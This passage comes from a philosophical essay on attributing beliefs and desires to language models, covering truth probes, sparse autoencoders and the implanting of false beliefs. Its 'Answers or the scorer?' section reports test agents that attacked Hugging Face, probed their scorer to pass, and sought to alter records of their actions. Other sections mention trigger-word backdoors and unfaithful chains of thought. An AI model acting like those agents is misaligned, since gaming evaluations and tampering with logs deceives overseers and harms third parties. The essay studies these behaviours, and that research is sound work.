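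The argument is careful, but it rests on one conversation and an expectation about what models can do, without measurements of how reliably they perform either task. It also leaves open exactly what the model intended, which may have been to make up a revolutionary very like Robespierre. We could test this by asking the model where Marion Starlight was born. It should say Arras if it meant Robespierre, but could pick any town if it was writing fiction. A single answer of "Arras" wouldn't settle the question, because good historical fiction borrows a lot from history, but a long series of accurate answers would make the fictional reading less and less useful.

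### Sceptical replies

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, GPT-4 did not refer to Robespierre, although we can hardly help reading its text as if it did.

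Interpretationists can't answer this by pointing out that the text obviously refers to Robespierre, because that uses the text's meaning to show that there is an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the text can't mean anything unless there is already an intention. But interpretationists can describe which words the model writes after which questions, without mentioning meaning, and argue that attributing an intention predicts this best. Whether that is enough for a real intention depends on whether interpretationism is right, and the argument gives no reason to accept interpretationism to someone who thinks that intentions require more than good predictions.

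One can also accept that the outputs have meaning without accepting everything Lederman and Mahowald claim. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names aren't connected to the chains of communication through which people pass names on, but that what it writes can still be true or false. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, focuses on reasons instead of meaning. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may be able to tell them. For Frankish, whether a chatbot is really conversing depends on whether it too has reasons for what it says. A chatbot could produce meaningful advice about Zelin without having any reason for giving it.

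### Agents with their goals written down

The case for attributing beliefs and desires to a language model is stronger when the model is part of a larger program that gives it a memory and lets it act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss such "language agents", particularly some that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. The program keeps a file of each agent's observations, written in ordinary English. It picks out the important entries and passes them to a language model, which writes a plan for the day, and the plan determines what the agent does.

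One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then met every resident of Smallville, invited them, and asked what they would like to do at the party. These conversations would be hard to connect without mentioning the party, so they meet Bennett's condition rather well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent like this believes something if its memory contains a sentence saying so, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence saying "You desire that" followed by the thing desired. These sentences count as beliefs and desires because of what the program does with them. This resembles Fodor's theory of inner sentences, except that we can read the sentences in the agent's memory file. We can also delete the sentence about the party and see whether the agent still invites people, which is a much better test of a desire than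 we can usually run on humans.

We can't tell how many beliefs the agent has just by reading the file. The file might contain both "The party is on 14 February" and "The party is on Valentine's Day". We may want to count these two entries as one belief, at least until the agent fails to connect the two descriptions, for example by booking two rooms.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that some theories lead to a different conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that being disposed to have certain conscious experiences is part of believing something, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, an agent that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Another worry is that theories based only on behaviour would count thermometers as having beliefs. Dennett replied that something counts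 as a believer only if treating it as one explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask both whether a language model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. Evidence about a model's internals might also help to distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour.

### Whose belief is it?

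Suppose a nurse tells the clinic's chatbot about a new trial in which Zelin prevented rashes. At the same moment, a doctor in another conversation tells it about a trial in which Zelin caused them. Both reports sound reliable, and in each conversation the chatbot bases its advice on the trial described there. If the model is the believer, it has contradictory beliefs about Zelin, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the two disagree with each other.

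In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates for what holds the beliefs, several of which they take from the philosopher David Chalmers.

| Candidate | What counts as one believer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All the conversations that one model holds | The model behaves too differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Everything that one piece of hardware runs | Hardware may run many conversations at once, and a conversation may move between machines |
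| Virtual instance | One model's part in one conversation | A service may switch models halfway through |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the model changes | The believer may be spread over several models |
| Instance-persona | A stretch of conversation in which one model keeps to one character | A new believer can begin with access to another's mental states |
| Model-persona | One character, in every conversation where a given model adopts it | No memories connect the conversations |

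Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists in a 2025 manuscript, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they look for whatever we can predict well by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. A model fails this test because no simple set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour both as the helpful assistant and as the pirate.

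This is a sensible way to choose, and it makes the two questions depend on each other. We can't say how coherent a set of beliefs is until we know whose beliefs to include, and we decide whose they are partly by which choice makes them coherent. Interpretationists already accept something similar for beliefs and desires, which they attribute together because neither explains behaviour alone. But we risk making any system look coherent by dividing it wherever it contradicts itself, so Goldstein and Lederman's restriction on dividing it too finely is very important.

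Jonathan Birch rejects the first four candidates in the table. A model produces its text one small piece at a time, and he argues that too little connects the steps for a single believer to last through them. In his view, only the transcript carries over, along with the fact that the same model processes it at each step, so the character we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses the results of its earlier processing, which contain much more than the transcript. This is a good reply if Birch is right that the issue is how much carries over, but it doesn't show that what carries over is a belief.

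Beckmann and Butlin think three candidates are still plausible: the virtual instance, the instance-persona and the model-persona. A conversation can push a model from a helpful character into one with incompatible values. On the virtual-instance view, one believer has changed character, as Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his brain. On the instance-persona view, a second believer has replaced the first. The nurse and the doctor probably both met the same helpful assistant, so on the model-persona view their two conversations belong to one believer. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that its contradictory beliefs may be no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

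We may not need to choose one candidate for every purpose. We should look at the nurse's conversation to predict what the chatbot will tell her next, and at the character or the model to find out why the chatbot is so friendly to everyone.

### Preferences and the wording of a choice

We can also try to find out what a model wants by offering it choices. Suppose we repeatedly ask a model whether it would rather help a patient or write a poem. If we assume the model is noisily rational, and it chooses to help the patient 88% of the time, then helping is worth about 2 units more to it than writing the poem, because e² ÷ (e² + 1) is about 0.88.

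Now suppose we had always mentioned the patient first, and that when we mention the poem first, the model chooses each option half the time, which implies a difference of 0. The two results fit if helping is worth 1 more than the poem and being mentioned first is worth another 1. Averaging over the two orders gives a more stable figure, but it assumes that the model doesn't care about the order. We could equally say that the model likes to choose whichever option comes first. We can't settle this from the choices alone, which is the problem of separating a planner from a reward function again.

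A preference that changes with the wording may still be real. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig in which the order of questions affected people's answers about their own values. With people, though, we can usually assume that the same person answered both times. If a change of wording makes a model adopt a different character, we may have averaged two sets of preferences into one that neither character has.

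Recent work suggests that this can happen. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, *Probing persona-dependent preferences in language models*, in which models apparently represented the same things as having different values depending on the persona. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which an ordinary model became "evil" after a conversation containing carefully chosen examples, such as risky financial advice. After special training, a single trigger word could suddenly produce such a change. So a model's choices are better evidence about what it wants in a particular role than about what it wants in general. A report that a model prefers helping patients should therefore include what came before the question.

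### Answers or the scorer?

Researchers have since had to tell apart the possible goals of AI agents outside experiments designed for that purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the automatic system that would decide whether they had passed, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

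The instructions told each agent to obtain a secret code by a prescribed method, and said that it would fail if it used any other. Some tasks were impossible to do by that method. Three kinds of evidence help to separate the two goals:

- Agents had already found a way to work out the codes without using the prescribed method. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there.
- Many agents were very confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.
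- The agents' written reasoning said that they hoped to learn how the scoring worked, and at least one leading agent seemed to lose interest when the search turned up nothing useful.

The first piece of evidence is the most convincing, because the two goals predict different behaviour in that case. The loss of interest is weaker evidence. Activity fell after the search found nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the agents had also stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control had shut them down.

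Understanding the scorer was probably not the agents' final goal, though. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code and fail them for using another method. An agent that wants to pass has a reason to study the scorer if it believes this, but a reason just to submit the code if it believes the code is enough. The difference between wanting answers and wanting to understand the scorer could therefore come entirely from a belief, just as Mara's trip to the pharmacy comes from a belief about the tablet and not from a dislike of it.

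We could test this by telling similar agents that the scorer doesn't check how they got the code. If they lost interest in the scorer, they had wanted to understand it only in order to pass. If they kept studying it, we would have some reason to think they wanted to understand it for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI didn't give them access to run it.

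They relied heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning. This is more direct than inferring goals from actions, though it could be misleading if the agents were writing for an audience. The agents were very interested in altering the records of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more believable. There was far too much of it for three people to read, so they used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered some of the agents under investigation, and it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

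It also isn't clear whose goal it was. Wijk and colleagues count each run of a model as a separate agent, which is close to the virtual-instance view. Some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer that would arrive only after they had finished. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task had no reason to do this. One reasoned that doing so would be altruistic, since it would help its peers and not itself. But nearly all its peers were runs of the same model, so if the model is what has goals, this was closer to self-interest than altruism. The behaviour may also have been neither, because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

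## 2022 to 2026: Looking for propositions inside language models

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer the agents' desires from what they did and wrote. Anyone who runs a language model has another source of evidence, because they can record every number the model computes. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list through dozens of layers. Interpretability researchers use records like these to try to explain what a model is doing.

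Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this research should aim to find propositional attitudes. He calls the programme propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they come and go. A few lines from a log of the clinic's chatbot might read:

- Goal: the patient's rash goes.
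- Judgment (confidence 0.9): Zelin prevents rashes.
- Goal: the patient takes Zelin.

Each line gives a kind of attitude and a proposition. A list of active concepts would not be enough because, as Chalmers points out, a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Identifying the proposition isn't enough either, because the chatbot could have different attitudes towards it. If the chatbot represents that the patient buys more Zelin, this could be a forecast, a goal, or something it is supposing for the sake of argument. The clinic should worry much more about the goal than the forecast.

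A complete log may be impossible, because a system could have endlessly many tacit beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, or searching for the ones that matter for some purpose. He also allows "goals" and "models of the world" in a sense that applies even to a thermostat, so researchers needn't first decide whether AI systems have minds.

In 1974 David Lewis described a similar project, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody knows all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a language model. They still need a theory of which computational facts amount to which attitudes. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to the information a state carries (what it correlates with), its use (what it causes), or both.

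### Training a probe for truth

A probe is a simple program, separate from the model, that learns to read some piece of information from the model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe for truth that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. The training goes like this:

1. Collect statements that people can confidently label, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
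2. Feed each statement to the language model and save the activations for its last word at a late layer. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
3. Give the probe these numbers without the words. It produces a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the statement is to be true.
4. Compare the estimate with the label and adjust the probe to reduce the error. The language model doesn't change.
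5. Test the probe on statements about a subject that it wasn't trained on.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science. This looked like evidence that the model marks statements as true or false in much the same way whatever the topic.

### What the word "not" did

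The training statements contained very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On the negated science statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 18%. These probes did better than that, but they hadn't learned that negating a statement reverses its truth value.

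Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. This helped only a little, and accuracy on the negated science statements was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

Such features are hard to rule out, because we can train a probe only on statements whose truth is clear to us. Nearly all of these statements would get the same label under "true", "true and easy to check online" and "commonly believed". The labels differ on disputed questions, which are often the ones where we most want to know what the model thinks.

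A method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probe's output, the training tries to make this quantity small, on average:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

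Burns and colleagues often found accuracy above 80%, but Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50% to 57% with simple statements and their negations. At the model's last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Outputs like these make both terms of the training loss tiny, but only about half the affirmative statements were true, so the probe had learned to detect negation.

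A probe could pass this test without detecting truth. For example, it could detect whether a statement is both true and widely believed. The probability that a statement is both, and the probability that it is false or not widely believed, also add up to 1.

Later researchers made good progress with negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix two signals, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training separates them. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Models therefore probably carry usable information about truth that the early probes failed to isolate.

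Probes still have trouble when the truth differs from what the user expects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on models told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the request. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other types, but did poorly on this test and on lies that flatter the user. In *Did You Lie?*, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations did much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

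### Four conditions for a belief

After the failures on negation, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions that a state inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** On questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer, most of the beliefs we read from it should be true. Otherwise they wouldn't help to explain why it performs so well.
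- **Coherence:** The beliefs should roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its content shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and medicines.
- **Use:** The model should use the state in the way that a belief would be used, to help determine what it writes.

To show why a model's use of information matters, Levinstein and Herrmann had described an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast prices well by reversing whatever the uncle says. The forecasts rely entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys and sells according to his own predictions. A probe could similarly extract accurate information that doesn't guide what the model does.

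We can test whether a network uses a representation by changing its activations. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the pieces' positions from its activations. When they changed the activations for "black tile on e4" to those for "white tile on e4", the network made moves better suited to a white tile. This is good evidence that the network was using a representation of the board, though a board game has far fewer possible facts than medicine.

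Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition for belief. A model that tracked truth about drugs in one way and truth about cities in another would not obviously have fewer beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They admit that they include the condition partly because a uniform representation is more useful to researchers.

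The conditions also barely cover attitudes other than belief. Chalmers makes the same criticism of probes. To train a probe for goals in the usual way, we would need many examples where we already knew the model's goal.

Even attitudes that resemble belief can be hard to distinguish. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in a certain era believed with other falsehoods. A probe that separated the two picked up a signal almost unrelated to the signal for truth. A model playing an eighteenth-century doctor might therefore endorse bloodletting without representing it as effective. According to the study, its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

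### Who lives where

A truth probe evaluates a sentence that we have chosen. It can't show what else the model might be representing, so it can't produce a thought log.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations with a very large number of units, only a few of which may be active at once. In 2024 researchers studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet using one with 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at any time. One unit responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the model, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

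Chalmers thinks this is an impressive way to find concepts, but he has some reservations. Just under half the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate unit. A unit for "sycophancy" was active when the model flattered people, but a model can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. There are also far too many propositions for each to have its own unit, so we need to know how the model combines concepts.

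Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France". A list of its active concepts might include Greg, Anna, Italy and France, but the list would be the same if Greg lived in France and Anna in Italy. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt investigated how models keep track of such pairings. As Chalmers explains, when a model binds two concepts, their activations share values in a particular "binding subspace". It is as if Greg and Italy shared one label, and Anna and France shared another.

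In 2024 Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used these shared values to build propositional probes. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a binding probe identifies which name goes with which country. The system combines the results into propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). With ten names and ten countries, the probes have to detect only twenty concepts to cover a hundred possible propositions.

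This method looks for a match between two parts of a pattern of activity. It doesn't need an identifiable part for each proposition, which Ramsey and colleagues' small 1990 networks lacked. It shows what a model represents while processing a text, but not how the model stores what it learned in training.

Matching labels would also solve only part of Bertrand Russell's problem about order. They are enough for Greg and Italy, because people live in countries and not the other way round. If a model is given "Desdemona loves Cassio", matching labels would link the two but wouldn't show who loves whom. Linking Zelin to the rash wouldn't show whether Zelin causes or prevents it. We would need further probes for the relation and for each thing's role in it. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but still "highly regimented".

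Some models already write out propositions when they reason in words before answering. This "chain of thought" may include goals and probabilities. Chalmers sees it as the easiest source for a thought log, but an unreliable one. A chain of thought can give false reasons for an answer, as Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023, and it probably leaves out many of the model's attitudes. It is also of little use for models that don't reason this way.

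Newer methods translate activations directly into text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions two from 2026, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. These are closer to what Chalmers asked for, because researchers don't have to choose a list of propositions in advance. Researchers would still need a rule for when two entries in the log are the same.

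### Implanting a false belief

It is easier to check whether we can detect a belief if we put it there ourselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe falsehoods, such as that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- They wrote a persuasive prompt that presented the claim as true.
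- They edited the model's connections to change what it associated with cakes.
- They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as though the claim were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document finetuning.

They then measured how deep the belief was. A deep belief should affect the model's work on related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should survive scrutiny, and its activations should resemble those for things the model really knows.

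Editing did badly by all these standards. Prompting worked well on the related tasks, and when the claims were implanted this way, an ordinary truth probe classified most of them as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the model often abandoned the claims in a debate with another model. Slocum and colleagues infer that the prompted model had known they were false.

Losing the debate is rather weak evidence for that, because the claims were false and a reasonable believer might well have given in to the other model's arguments. Better evidence is that the prompted model also tended to drop the claims when the researchers only told it that it had learned something false and should rely on common sense and first principles.

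Models trained on the invented documents usually maintained the claims in both tests, and longer reasoning made little difference. They did so less reliably when the claims contradicted basic science. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Chalmers suggests treating unstable verdicts like this as "in-between" cases of believing, a term he takes from Eric Schwitzgebel.

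Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and tested the probe on claims it hadn't seen in training. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that the probe catches. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to traces of that wording.

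Document training must be repeated for each new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger instead tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appeared between certain markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents supporting thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim, and tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

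They define "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They also count an answer as a failure if it cites the prompt as its source. This rule suits their purpose of making a model treat an invented situation as real during a safety test. But it would be a bad way to count beliefs in people, since Mara can believe that Zelin prevents a rash and add that her doctor told her so.

The activations gave some support to the behavioural results. Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates what words the activations in a model's middle layers point towards, to measure how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up often when the original model received a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more for false claims than for true ones. The trained model still abandoned the belief more often when users challenged it than models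 that had acquired the belief through document training.

Implanting one belief in a model can change others. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, though their own model kept most of that ability. The replacement proposal calls for changing one belief and seeing what someone does differently. If the training also changes what else the model takes to be real, we can't attribute every difference in behaviour to the belief we meant to change.

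### Asking in other words

Once a model seems to have a belief, we can change the wording and see whether the belief is still there. A truth probe is of limited help. If we trust the probe and it classifies one sentence as true and another as false, the model presumably has different attitudes to them. But it may classify both "Zelin prevents a rash" and "Paris is in France" as true, and these clearly aren't the same belief. Implanting a belief in one wording and testing for it in another is more informative.

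Beliefs implanted by training on documents hold up well when the wording changes. Slocum and colleagues' oven and bakery tasks didn't repeat the implanted claim, but the claim still affected the model's answers. Training on varied documents also implanted beliefs better than training on paraphrases of a single text. Another AI model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Such judgments can distinguish 450°F from 350°F, but they don't provide a general rule for deciding when two contents are the same.

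The implanted "facts" were also more than single propositions. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, doesn't settle whether a year is still the same length, so Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world where each claim was true. Strictly speaking, they measured whether a model believed enough of a story. This is a sensible response to holism, but two models could pass the test while disagreeing about the length of a year.

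Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to survive paraphrase. In their example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same result because they describe the same state of affairs. This standard works in that case, but it is close to the coarser rules for content. "Zelin prevents a rash" and "Ostrel prevents a rash" also describe the same state of affairs, so Mara would count as incoherent for believing only one of them, when she has merely failed to learn a brand name. We need a rule for which rewordings preserve content before we can apply the coherence condition fairly.

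A person or model should accept both "Zelin is Ostrel" and "Ostrel is Zelin" or neither, but can accept "Scratching causes the rash" without accepting its reverse. An early test of reversal came from a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They edited a model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers reports that the edit seemed to work in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

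This result is suggestive, but Rome has other towers, and a person who thought the Eiffel Tower was there might have named one of those. A fairer question would be whether the Eiffel Tower is one of Rome's sights. The more general worry about editing has held up better, since the newer method that Slocum and colleagues tested in 2025 often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest.

Edits also carried over poorly between languages. Chalmers reports that the edited systems handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, and concludes that the method hadn't found a robust representation of the concept. Kripke's Pierre also keeps a French name and an English one apart, but he doesn't know that they name the same city. If a model can translate "fromage" correctly but an edit about cheese doesn't affect what it writes about fromage, the edit has probably changed how the model uses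 a word more than what it believes about cheese. This is a fault in the edit, and doesn't show that ordinary training gives models separate beliefs for each language.

Document training would also let us try the substitution test on a model. We could train one copy on documents saying that Zelin prevents a rash, and a second copy on the same documents plus others saying that Ostrel is Zelin. Then we could tell each copy about a patient who is starting to get a rash and has only Ostrel in her cabinet. The first copy should send her to the pharmacy, where Mara would also go, and the second should tell her to take the Ostrel.

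Suppose the second copy also sends her to the pharmacy, and says yes when we ask whether Ostrel is Zelin. On the Russellian rule, it already had a single belief about the drug but failed to use it when the drug was called Ostrel. On the Fregean rule, it has a belief about Zelin and hasn't drawn the conclusion about Ostrel. Its activations might show how similar its states for the two names are, but we would still have to decide how similar they must be to count as the same belief.
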